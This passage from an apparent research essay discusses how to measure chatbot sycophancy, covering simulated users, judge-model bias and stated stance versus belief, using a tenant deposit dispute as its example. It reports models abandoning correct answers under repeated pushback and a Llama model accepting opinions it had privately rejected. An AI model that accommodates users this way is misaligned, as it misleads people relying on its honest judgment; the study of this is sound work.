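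Five of the six models showed no significant overall bias, but they were often wrong about individuals. The average error was between 0.64 and 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The models changed their views more often than people did, but by less, and most of them chose the neutral position too often. The simulations failed altogether without people's real starting views. A simulated tenant would therefore probably miss the rare, large changes of mind that matter most in a delusional spiral.

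Simulated users are also too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users in customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, more alike in style, and less likely to push back when the assistant made a mistake. *SimulatorArena* (2025), by contrast, concludes that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants. That may be right for some tasks, but a simulation that matches how people rate an assistant may not match how the assistant changes their views.

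Simulated users are much easier to defend in the matched conversations, where the researchers are measuring the chatbot and the user only has to hold a position and argue for it. Some real conversations are still needed to check that the chatbot responds to people in the same way.

Judge models have their own biases. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the quality of conversations higher than the participants did, by 18% of the rating scale. Random errors shrink measured gaps. If a judge reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, a true gap of 60 percentage points between the two sides will look like 48. A judge that classifies politeness as agreement will instead exaggerate the gap. Researchers can hide the user's side from the judge and have people check a sample that includes plenty of the rare verdicts.

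### Stated stance and belief

Even a perfect judge can assess only what the chatbot wrote. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that when users kept pushing back, models that reason in writing before they answer often kept their reasoning correct through all eight turns but switched to a wrong final answer. Counting changed answers would not distinguish these models from ones whose reasoning had also changed.

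Li and colleagues found a similar gap with posts expressing unpopular opinions. In its replies to the user, a Llama model partly accepted 46.8% of the opinions it had rejected in its independent assessment. Ko and Geiping asked models for their own stance and for how correct a statement was, given the conversation so far. If the deposit chatbot's stance moves to 70 but its correctness rating stays at 50, it is probably accommodating the tenant rather than reassessing the case.

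These measurements don't show what a model believes, if it believes anything. *BASIL* uses "belief" only for the probabilities that a model reports, and makes no claim about the model's inner states. That is enough for most purposes, because users also see only what the model writes.

People's ratings are an imperfect guide to their beliefs. A tenant might choose 90 out of anger, or to please the researchers. Researchers can check the rating by asking how much of the £200 the tenant would accept to settle the dispute. This is especially useful if the landlord is really offering to pay. A tenant who calls the deduction theft but would happily take £60 may be less sure of winning than the rating suggests.
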